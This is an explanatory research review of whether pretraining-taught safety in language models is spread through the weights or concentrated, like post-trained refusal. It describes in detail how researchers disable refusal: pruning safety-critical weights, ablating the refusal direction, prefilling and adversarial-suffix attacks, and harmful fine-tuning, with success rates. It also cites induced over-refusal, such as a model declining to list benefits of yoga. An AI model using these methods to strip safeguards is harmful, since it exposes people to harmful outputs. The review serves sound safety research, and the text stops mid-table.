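# Whether safety learned in pretraining is spread through a language model's weights or concentrated like post-trained refusal

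## The question and what "distributed" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, by far the longer stage, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large text corpus, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably act as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant through shorter rounds of instruction tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Most developers have left safety to post-training, where the model learns to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for instructions for making explosives.

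Researchers have found that this learned refusal depends on surprisingly little of a post-trained model. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) got Llama-2 chat models to comply with most harmful requests by deleting about 3% of their weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that erasing one direction from the internal states of 13 chat models, including the Llama-2 models, was enough to suppress most refusals.

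Some developers now teach safety during pretraining instead, partly in the hope that it will be more deeply embedded in the model. Does this safety also depend on a few weights or directions, or does it spread through the network? "Spread through the network" can mean at least five things, and an experiment that settles one may leave the others open.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

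A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the model runs. A mid-sized model has several billion of them. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, so they change from prompt to prompt. Some experiments on refusal edit weights and others edit activations, and the two kinds of experiment measure different things.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with two modules each. The attention module moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. The standard picture of how these modules fit together comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small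 model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. A module "reads" from this vector and "writes" to it, which is to say that it takes its input from the vector and adds its output back. If one leaves out some normalization steps, the state after the last layer is therefore a plain sum:

final state = token embedding + (attention output + MLP output) of layer 1 + … + (attention output + MLP output) of layer L

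A direction in this space is a vector r of length one, and the dot product r·x measures how far an activation x extends along it. Such directions often track a recognizable property of the text. To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set at a given layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other. They did this for every layer and several positions, then kept the candidate that worked best. To remove the direction, they replaced every activation x with x − (r·x)r at all layers and positions, and the models refused far less. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse more, even when the request was harmless. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

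### What counts as safety learned in pretraining

The yoga reply is a refusal, but it doesn't protect anyone. A reply is a refusal if it declines the request, and harmless if it contains nothing harmful. Arditi and colleagues scored the two separately, detecting refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and harmful content with a classifier. A base model can be harmless without refusing anything, for instance because it rambles. So when a base model has a low attack success rate (ASR, the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer), one still has to check whether it refused or did something else.

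Three different things go by the name of safety learned in pretraining.

One kind of safety learned in pretraining is refusal that a base model picks up from ordinary web text. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) notes that base models already refuse some harmful instructions without having been trained to. A comment under the forum post *base llms refuse too* gives a rate of 13% for Pythia 12B, a base model. Its pretraining corpus, the Pile, predates ChatGPT, which matters because a base model trained on newer web text may simply have copied refusals by other assistants. With a system prompt that described a helpful assistant, however, the same model refused every harmful request, often by claiming it was incapable of helping. I would not put much weight on either figure alone, because the rate depends so heavily on the prompt.

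Another is safety that developers teach by deliberately changing the pretraining data, which produces pretraining-aligned models. For SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote harmful web pages with explanatory context and added refusal dialogues and moral instruction texts. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a second family, pretrained with regular safety reflection. Before any fine-tuning, two versions gave harmful completions to 2.92% and 1.01% of the test prompts, compared with 9.89% for the baseline.

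The last is ignorance. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered texts on dual-use biology out of the corpus and pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models lacked the knowledge and substantially resisted even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material. But they had not learned to refuse anything, and they could use the dangerous information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. This speculation fits a result from Maini and colleagues, who saw harmful answers become more frequent when they pretrained on only the safest documents.

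Researchers can look for the weights that produce a refusal, but no weights produce a model's ignorance of virology. Deleting weights also can't bring out a protocol that the model never learned. The durability of models trained on filtered data is therefore not evidence that safety is distributed, even though a deeply embedded safeguard would be durable too.

Whether a behavior survives fine-tuning also doesn't show how widely it is spread through the weights, so the two have to be measured separately. A refusal mechanism that occupies few weights may survive fine-tuning that happens to leave those weights alone, and a widely spread one may fail when fine-tuning shifts every weight a little.

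### Five senses of "distributed"

In the most literal sense, a behavior is distributed if it depends on many individual weights. Researchers test this by setting weights to zero and observing what the model stops doing. Even a small percentage of the weights can be a large number, since 3% of a model with seven billion weights is about 200 million.

A second sense concerns directions, or rank. Any weight matrix splits into independent channels, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called a singular value. The ordinary rank is the number of channels with nonzero strength. This count is not very informative for trained networks, because nearly all their weight matrices keep full rank (*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). A more useful measure is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values (the squared Frobenius norm)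 divided by the square of the largest one.

A matrix's stable rank is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of (100 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 100 = 1.03, while one with singular values 5, 5, 5 and 5 has a stable rank of (25 + 25 + 25 + 25) / 25 = 4. Both have an ordinary rank of 4, and their sums of squares are almost equal, at 103 and 100. Their stable ranks differ because the first matrix acts mostly along one direction and the second acts equally along four. *MSign* (2026) treats stable rank as a measure of how spread out the singular values are. Because stable rank describes a matrix and not a behavior, using it to study safety requires a matrix that isolates safety, such as the change in weights that safety training alone produced.

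Distribution across layers concerns which layers produce the behavior. A signal can be visible in layers that did not produce it. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so a refusal signal that is clear in layer 15 may have come from layer 4, or a little from each layer in between.

Distribution across token positions concerns how far into a reply safety training still changes the model's predictions. This distance, counted in tokens, is called token depth. According to earlier work cited by Maini and colleagues, post-training changes the first few tokens at most. A model with such a shallow safeguard may refuse when it writes its own opening words, but continue with a harmful answer when an attacker has written a compliant opening for it. Token depth doesn't determine how many weights are involved, since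 safety could in principle draw on every layer and still stop affecting predictions after five tokens.

Finally, safety may be entangled with general ability. Wei and colleagues explain that to decline a request for the steps of a fraud, a model must parse the request, recognize that fraud is illegal and harmful, and compose a suitable reply. Much of this work is not specific to safety. A behavior is separable to the extent that one can remove it without loss of general ability. Even a behavior that depends on very few weights, say 3%, may not be separable if the model also needs those weights to write ordinary sentences. This sense of "distributed" arguably matters most to anyone who wants safety to resist deliberate removal, because stripping out an entangled safeguard would also damage the model's general ability.

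### How the senses come apart

A matrix with more non-zero weights can have fewer active directions. A four-by-four matrix filled with ones has 16 non-zero weights, but its singular values are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so its stable rank is 1. The four-by-four identity matrix has only four non-zero weights, but its singular values are all 1, so its stable rank is 4.

The count of non-zero weights also depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the residual stream, together with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. For the matrix of 16 ones, a suitable rotation of the matrix's output gives a matrix with four twos in one row and zeros elsewhere. The number of non-zero weights falls from 16 to four, but the singular values stay the same. Weight counts are therefore a poor guide to rank, though they still matter for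 pruning, which removes the weights a model actually has.

The gap is wider in a whole network. The final state is a sum, so its component along the refusal direction r is also a sum, with one term for each module. *Weight Patching* (2026) divides the sum further, into individual MLP neurons, each of which adds its activation times a fixed row of weights. A neuron's contribution to refusal is then its activation times the dot product of that row with r.

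Suppose a model has 32 layers with two modules each, and each of the 64 modules adds 0.5 along the refusal direction, for a total of 32. In a second model, one module adds 32 and the other 63 add nothing. Both models end with the same value along this direction. If refusal depends on that final value, removing the direction disables refusal in both models, so the result doesn't show whether refusal came from the whole network or from a single module.

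Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the weights. They subtracted r(rᵀW), the part that writes along r, from every matrix W that writes to the residual stream (the embeddings, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs). This edit too is both narrow and widespread, because the change to each matrix has rank one, the lowest possible, but alters nearly every entry of those matrices in every layer. The edit doesn't show that all those weights take part in refusal, since the method works without identifying which of them do.

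The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a direction that steers refusal is not necessarily the only way the model represents refusal. If refusal survives the removal of one direction, the model may use several directions, or the researchers may have picked a poor one.

### Three candidate answers

One answer is that pretraining spreads safety out. On this view, what a model learns early becomes part of its core, while post-training adds an outer layer that later training or an attacker can peel away. Maini and colleagues call this the "Outer Onion Hypothesis". It is primarily a claim about depth and durability, and predicting how many weights or directions encode safety requires further assumptions.

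Another answer is that concentration depends on what a model is taught, not when. A narrow lesson, such as opening replies to a certain class of requests with an apology, would be concentrated at whatever stage the model learned it, and a broad lesson would be distributed. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) is relevant because it found that the post-training method changes how a model computes refusal internally.

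The remaining possibility is that pretraining builds a broad understanding of harm, which the model needs to predict text about crime, cruelty or danger, and post-training adds a narrow decision to refuse that draws on this understanding. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports that refusal directions from base models transfer only to a limited extent to their post-trained versions. Post-training therefore changes something about refusal, even where the base model could already refuse.

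## The concentrated form of safety in post-trained models

All three answers assume that refusal in post-trained models is concentrated. This assumption comes from experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Arditi and colleagues, and from a third paper from 2024 that measured how far into a reply safety training has an effect. Later researchers have disputed these results, and a fair comparison with pretraining-aligned models has to use the version of the claim that still holds given their objections.

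### Scoring individual weights

Wei and colleagues looked for safety-critical weights, whose removal sharply reduces refusal of harmful requests but leaves general ability largely intact. They studied the Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using two sets of example exchanges. The safety set paired requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, with refusals that Llama-2 7B chat had written. The utility set contained ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to safety. They used 128 exchanges from each set to score every weight for its importance to the replies.

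Both of their scores come from research on pruning, which makes networks smaller by deleting weights. The SNIP score estimates how much the model's predictions would change if a weight were zero. Let L be the loss, in this case the negative log-probability that the model gives to the reply in an example. Then

SNIP(w) = average over the examples of |w · ∂L/∂w|

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the change in loss per unit of change in w. Setting w to zero changes w by −w, so the product approximates the size of the resulting change in loss. If w is 0.2 and the derivative is −0.5, setting w to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1. The absolute value removes the sign, so a weight that works against refusal can score as high as one that supports it.

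The Wanda score needs no derivative. For the weight that connects input j of a matrix to output i, it is

Wanda(wᵢⱼ) = |wᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖

where ‖xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j across all the reply tokens. A weight scores high when it is large and its input tends to be large. Wanda therefore approximates a weight's effect on the output of its own matrix, while SNIP approximates its effect on the model's final prediction.

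Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores stopped the 7B model from refusing, but it also lowered the model's average accuracy on six standard tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Random guessing would give about 0.375, since three of the tests have two options per question and three have four. The weights that matter most for writing a refusal are evidently also needed for writing any other text.

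Wei and colleagues therefore turned to set-difference pruning. In each row of a weight matrix, they zeroed the weights in the top few percent by safety score, except those also in the top few percent by utility score. With both cut-offs at 5%, this removed 2.41% of the weights, so slightly more than half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights.

### From weights to ranks

The same paper introduced ActSVD, a method of rank attribution, which finds the few directions within a weight matrix's output on which a behavior depends. A singular value decomposition of the matrix W alone would not help, because W serves every behavior of the model at once. ActSVD brings in the behavior through the data:

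1. Run the model on the example replies and collect the inputs X that reach the matrix.
2. Compute the outputs WX and decompose them into directions, ordered by how much of the output lies along each.
3. Keep the top r directions as the columns of a matrix U. The product UUᵀW is then the matrix of rank r or less that best reproduces the original outputs on these examples.

Wei and colleagues did this once with the safety examples and once with the utility examples. This gave them two projections, Πˢ onto the top safety directions and Πᵘ onto the top utility directions. They then subtracted from W the matrix

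ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

which is the part of the output that lies in the top safety directions, minus whatever of it also lies in the top utility directions. In two dimensions, suppose the top safety direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the top utility direction is (1, 0). An output of (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.8, 0). The edit leaves the component that general ability uses and deletes the remainder.

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that an attacker appends to a request and optimizes to get past refusal.

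| Model | Removed | Plain harmful requests not refused | Not refused with adversarial suffix | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat | 0.86% of weights | 6% | 97% | 0.58 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 2.41% of weights | 92% | 97% | 0.51 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 6 of 4,096 ranks per matrix | 71% | 97% | 0.58 |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 1.72% of weights | 96% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Llama-2 13B chat | up to 120 of 5,120 ranks per matrix | 41% | 97% | 0.61 |
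| Llama-2 13B chat | up to 120 ranks, sparing fewer utility directions | 91% | 100% | 0.52 |

Wei and colleagues limited their search to about 3% of the weights and 2.5% of the ranks (fewer than 100 of 4,096). These upper limits are usually reported as the share of the model that safety occupies. In the 7B model, removing six ranks per matrix was enough to end most refusals without reducing accuracy. That is only 0.15% of the ranks, but they edited seven matrices in each of 32 layers, so they removed up to 1,344 directions in all.

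The table also shows that the edits were less selective and less complete than the summary suggests. Guessing would score 0.375, so a fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51 removes about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. In the 13B model, removing enough ranks to end most refusals also lowered accuracy considerably. With less than 1% of its weights removed, the 7B model still refused plain requests and failed only under attack. Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so nonsense would also have counted as unsafe.

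Few weights were critical to refusal, but information about harmfulness could be found throughout the network. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention modules). About half of the heads separated harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy, and the least accurate head reached 78%. Yet deleting the most accurate heads ended fewer refusals than set-difference pruning did for the same loss in the model's accuracy. Finding information about harmfulness in many parts of a pretraining-aligned model would therefore not show that its safety is more distributed than Llama-2 chat's.

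### Freezing the safety-critical weights

If refusal depends on a few known weights, freezing those weights should protect it. Wei and colleagues tested this during benign fine-tuning (further training on harmless data), which often weakens refusal. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the 7B model on small numbers of ordinary instructions.

After fine-tuning on 100 examples with no weights frozen, the model stopped refusing 94% of harmful requests. The figure was still 94% with 48% of the weights frozen, and 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing helped only when they fine-tuned on ten examples, where the figure fell from 53% to 23% at the highest freezing setting. They attribute this to fine-tuning creating new pathways around the old mechanism.

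This result complicates the same paper's suggestion that fine-tuning may undo safety so easily because few weights are safety-critical. Fine-tuning undid safety here without changing those weights, so their small number can't be the whole reason, though it does explain why pruning them removes safety.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction r by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average activation on harmful ones. Removing r from the activations tests whether refusal depends on it.

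The 13 chat models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Their developers had aligned some by fine-tuning and others by preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Removing r suppressed refusal in all 13, which is a large part of why the result has been influential. The pruning experiments covered only one model family, and Wei and colleagues warn that other aligned models may behave differently.

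The size of the effect varied widely between models. On the 159 standard harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, removal raised the share of harmful answers from 7.0% to 79.2% in Qwen 7B, but the share reached only 22.6% in Llama-2 7B and 4.4% in Llama-2 70B. These models ran with their default system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Without a system prompt, the share after removal was 79.9% in Llama-2 7B and 62.9% in Llama-2 70B.

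A few lines of text restored much of the refusal in Llama-2, even though the direction r was no longer available. Arditi and colleagues think the content of the prompt doesn't fully explain this, and that the models may differ in how they respond to system-level instructions in general. Llama-2 seems to have a way of refusing that doesn't depend on r, or r captured only part of the mechanism.

### Token depth

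The third measurement concerns the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared aligned models with the base models from which developers had made them. At each position t in a reply, both models give a probability for every possible next token v. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

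KL(t) = Σᵥ P_aligned(v) · ln [P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)]

Both probabilities are conditional on the request and the reply up to position t. The value is in nats and is zero when the models agree exactly.

To see what the numbers mean, reduce the vocabulary to two options, a refusal opening and everything else. Suppose the aligned model gives the refusal opening a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence is

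0.95 · ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.90) ≈ 2.14 − 0.14 ≈ 1.99 nats.

If the aligned model gives a token at a later position a probability of 0.52 and the base model gives it 0.50, the same formula yields about 0.0008 nats. The difference at the first position is about 2,500 times as large. If every later position looked like this, almost all the effect of alignment would be in the opening.

Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then ran the base and aligned versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B over these answers. For both pairs of models, the next-token predictions of the base and aligned versions diverged much more at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted its next words much as the base model did.

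Base models can appear safe when their replies begin with a refusal. Llama-2 7B chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the base model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, but they lacked the tendency to start one. This fits the last of the three candidate answers, in which post-training adds a narrow decision to something learned in pretraining.

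The reverse experiment is a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. Llama-2 7B chat went from almost no harmful answers to 42.1% after five such tokens, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after 40, so most of the increase came from the first five. The model still avoided a harmful answer 43% of the time after 40 tokens, but some of that may not reflect safety, since the base model, which had no safety training, also failed to give a harmful answer to about three in ten requests.

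Wei and colleagues found that set-difference pruning worked about as well when they computed safety scores on just the opening judgment of each refusal ("I am sorry" and the like) as when they used the full refusals. The safety-critical weights in Llama-2 chat may therefore be largely the weights that produce the opening. If so, the sparsity of those weights and the shallowness of refusal reflect the same fact and shouldn't count as independent evidence of concentration.

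Token depth also explains better than sparsity why fine-tuning is so destructive. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B chat on 100 harmful examples, and the ASR rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six training steps. The model's predictions for the first few tokens changed most. They then repeated the attack with a training objective that penalized changes in the model's predictions, strongly for the first five tokens of a reply and weakly after that. The final ASR was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing weights had failed because fine-tuning could still change other weights. Constraining the output prevents this too, because the constraint applies to the opening tokens whichever weights produce them.

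### Whether shallow safety is inevitable

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a divergence of about 1.8 nats at early positions in Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.5 nats at late ones. A four-token prefilling attack succeeded 47.5% of the time.

In the two-option example, half a nat would correspond to a probability of 0.95 in one model and 0.50 in the other, which is not negligible. But the difference may have little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues looked at which tokens the base model still gave a higher probability than the aligned model did, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. KL divergence measures every change that post-training makes, including style, so it can overstate how deep the safety goes.

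Bach and colleagues argue that shallow safety arises because any method that trains a model to predict one token after another gives early tokens a stronger training signal than later ones. If they are right, safety dialogues in a pretraining corpus might also produce shallow safety, because pretraining uses the same objective.

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem more to the training examples. People who write training replies have no reason to begin with a harmful answer and then refuse. A model that learns from its own replies rarely sees this pattern either, because it has already learned to refuse at once. To test the effect of changing the examples, they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B chat on 256 artificial replies. About half of the time, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary exchanges to preserve the model's general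 ability. The success rate of the 40-token prefilling attack fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, and the divergence at later positions rose, but the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

Because a few hundred examples could do this, I find the explanation from the training data more convincing than one from the objective alone. The order of training may matter too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard direct preference optimization with a version that follows a staged curriculum. At positions 20 to 100 of harmful replies, the average suppression of unsafe tokens across three models was 3.3 with the standard version and 9.0 with the curriculum. Both versions are post-training, so post-training does not inherently limit safety to the opening of a reply.

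A model's activations can also encode harm deep into a reply even when the model doesn't act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and examined the activations at those tokens. These activations separated harmful from harmless content more clearly the longer the reply had gone on, while activations at ordinary reply tokens gave a much weaker signal. Shallowness in Qi and colleagues' sense therefore describes the model's predictions, and doesn't imply that its activations have stopped encoding harm by the tenth token.

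### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, investigated whether refusal has more than one direction by searching for others with optimization instead of averaging. They looked for directions that make the model refuse when added and answer harmful requests when removed, with as little effect as possible on harmless requests.

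They found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. A cone here is the set of all sums λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, where the b's are perpendicular unit vectors and the λ's are nonnegative and not all zero. The effect became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models, where removing a direction sampled from the cone more often did little.

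Even a five-dimensional cone takes up only about 0.3% of the residual stream in the smallest of the Qwen models, which has 1,536 dimensions. The directions in the cone also don't act as backups for one another. If they did, removing one would leave refusal in place, but Wollschläger and colleagues got many harmful answers by removing a single direction from the cone. This suggests that refusal can fail in several ways, which weakens the case that distributed safety will be robust.

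Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because what one layer does with one direction may influence another direction later in the network. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this, so they used a stricter test of independence, in which removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer. They found several directions that came close to passing, each less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-of-means direction. These directions each seem to contribute partly to refusal, and they are better evidence of a distributed mechanism than the cones are.

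The method is partly circular, though, because Wollschläger and colleagues used optimization targets that they had obtained by removing or adding the difference-of-means direction and recording the model's replies. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. There could well be more independent directions than they found.

The same paper also has evidence on whether refusal can be separated from other abilities. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, removing the difference-of-means direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the optimized direction lowered it only to 51.4. Some of the apparent entanglement between refusal and other abilities therefore came from choosing the direction imprecisely.

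### Different kinds of refusal

A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate difference-of-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions were clearly different. The cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

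When Joad and colleagues added these directions to the activations, however, most of them made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. A direction from requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it was not human, while one from safety refusals led it to mention harm and illegality. Joad and colleagues then applied sparse autoencoders to the activations. These are networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found a core of features common to the different kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to certain styles or topics.

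Directions can share such a core and still look quite different from each other. For example, if 11 directions of length one all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other (an angle of 60 degrees), their average has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with each of them. That average can therefore approximate all 11 directions reasonably well.

This may be why a mixed direction, which Joad and colleagues computed from prompts of all 11 kinds, worked best in the removal tests. Removing it ended 87.1% of refusals of harmful prompts in Qwen 7B, 69.5% in Llama 3 8B and 81.1% in Gemma 2 9B. Removing most directions for single kinds of refusal ended far fewer, and in Gemma none ended more than 14.1%.

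According to the main text, removing the safety-derived direction makes safety refusals collapse, but in the accompanying table, removing the general safety direction ended only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. These figures are also hard to reconcile with the results of Arditi and colleagues, who suppressed refusal with one direction in the same Qwen and Llama models. They used 128 prompts of each type instead of 32, which may partly explain the difference. A poor estimate of the direction could produce a weak result in a pretraining-aligned model too.

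### Is there a safety subspace in the weights?

The broadest challenge comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They examined the change that post-training makes to each weight matrix,

Δ = W_aligned − W_base

and ordered its directions by size. The largest few form a candidate safety subspace, of the kind that some proposed defenses try to protect during fine-tuning. In a second version, they replaced the aligned model with a base model that they had fine-tuned only on safe replies.

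Next they fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on either mathematics problems or harmful exchanges. An equal share of the weight changes from each kind of training fell within the candidate subspace, and a random subspace of the same size captured just as much. A subspace specific to safety should have captured more of the change from harmful training. Changes within the candidate subspace affected behavior more than changes within a random one, but this was true for mathematics as well as harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training is effective along these directions.

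A comparison of the main directions of each weight change supported the same conclusion. The largest overlap was between the changes from harmful fine-tuning and from training on mathematics. The changes from post-training and harmful fine-tuning overlapped less, although the two push safety in opposite directions and might be expected to act on the same part of the weights. In the models tuned only for safety, the largest overlap was between the changes from safety tuning and from training on mathematics.

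This result is compatible with that of Wei and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Wei and colleagues also found that the model depended on the top safety directions. Removing just one from each matrix, without sparing the utility directions, cut accuracy to 0.38. They could remove without this damage only the small part left after subtracting the utility directions. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the large directions and made no such subtraction.

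Their overlap measure would also probably miss anything as narrow as a refusal direction, because it averages over all the directions in the smaller of the two subspaces. If two subspaces of 100 directions each share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their overlap is 0.01. The same problem affects their comparison of activations, where those from two datasets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from harmless prompts. They also took these activations from the last token of the reply, whereas Arditi and colleagues took theirs from the end of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply.

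The harmful training also had little effect in some cases. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, it raised Qwen 2.5 1.5B's score from 1.55 to only 2.09, which leaves little harmful learning to separate from the rest. The effect was larger in Llama 3.2 1B, which went from 2.80 to 4.07. Overall, the experiments are good evidence against a large region of the weights that serves only safety, but they don't rule out a small one.

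### What still holds

The claim that refusal depends on few directions has held up best. Researchers have found such directions in many model families using different methods, though later work changes the number from one to several. Removing one direction from a pretraining-aligned model and checking whether refusal survives is therefore no longer enough to tell whether its safety is spread out or concentrated. Post-trained models can also keep some refusal after such a removal, as Llama-2 did with its system prompt. An informative test would compare the pretraining-aligned model with a matched control, using equally well-estimated directions for both.

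The claim about weights is based on narrower evidence, since the 3% figure comes from two sizes of Llama-2 chat. That figure is for weights that produce refusals, whereas later pruning experiments on OLMo-3 target weights that produce harmful answers, so their percentages measure something different.

Safety in post-trained models often mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, but this depends on what the training examples contain. If a pretraining-aligned model resists prefilling, the reason may be that its data included texts that start harmfully and then change course, rather than that it learned from them in pretraining. The right comparison is a model that saw such texts in post-training.

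Whether safety can be separated from general ability is the least settled question. Even in post-trained models, the most important safety weights and directions are entangled with general ability, and only a small remainder can be cleanly separated. Entanglement in a pretraining-aligned model would therefore distinguish it from post-trained models only if that remainder were smaller or missing.

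## Models trained for safety from the start, and what survives fine-tuning

Few pretraining-aligned models exist, because testing a change to the pretraining data usually means training a model from scratch. Most of what researchers know about them is whether their safety survives post-training, attacks and further fine-tuning. Some hold up better than their controls. It is less clear whether this means their safety is spread through the network, because none of their developers counted the weights or directions it depends on.

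### SafeLM's training data

Maini and colleagues pretrained SafeLM on 600 billion tokens, using the architecture and settings of SmolLM2, an existing small model. The corpus contained educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text.

Maini and colleagues began by scoring the web text for harmfulness, from 0 (safe) to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, and two classifiers scored the rest. One was Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model given the same scoring instructions, and the other was a smaller network trained on scored examples. The researchers used the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful text but also flags more safe text.

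Pages with a score of 0 were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explanations, using 12 prompts for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. For example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten text totaled more than 100 billion tokens.

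Pages with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines. Names and occupations replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant", which made the dialogues more varied. A language model then turned the dialogues into articles about the ethics of each case, and these articles are the moral education data.

The instructions for the dialogues required the second speaker to acknowledge the request, say clearly that they cannot help, and explain why. The refusal therefore comes near the start of the reply. Qi and colleagues made refusal deeper by using replies that start a harmful answer and then stop, and these dialogues contain none. If they are right that shallow refusal comes from the training examples, these dialogues would teach shallow refusal too, even in pretraining. The rewritten pages might do more to deepen refusal, because they put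 warnings and context in the middle of text about harmful subjects.

### The warning token and SafeBeam

The last part of the method is a special warning token. Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions only in unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length. (Using 3% or 10% gave a higher attack success rate.) The model learns to predict this token like any other, so the probability it gives to the token is a running estimate of how unsafe the text is.

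SafeBeam is a decoding method, a procedure for choosing the model's words, that uses this estimate:

1. Keep several partial replies and extend each with likely next tokens.
2. For every extended reply, compute the probability that the warning token would come next.
3. Discard the half of the replies for which this probability is highest.
4. Of the rest, keep the replies with the highest overall probability, and repeat.

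A low ASR with SafeBeam therefore depends on both the model's own predictions and a filter applied at every token. Only ordinary sampling shows how the model behaves without the filter.

### Results before and after fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues first gave the base models prompts that begin a harmful text. The control, which was pretrained on unmodified data, continued 44% of them harmfully, and SafeLM 11%. All models then went through nearly the same instruction tuning, which included about 10% refusal examples, so the control also had ordinary post-trained safety. They describe the attack success rate (ASR) after this stage as near zero for every model, but they also write that benign fine-tuning then nearly quadrupled the control's ASR, which would put its starting point at about 10%.

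The benign fine-tuning used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning, on four standard sets of harmful requests, for models whose pretraining data grew step by step.

| Pretraining data | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|
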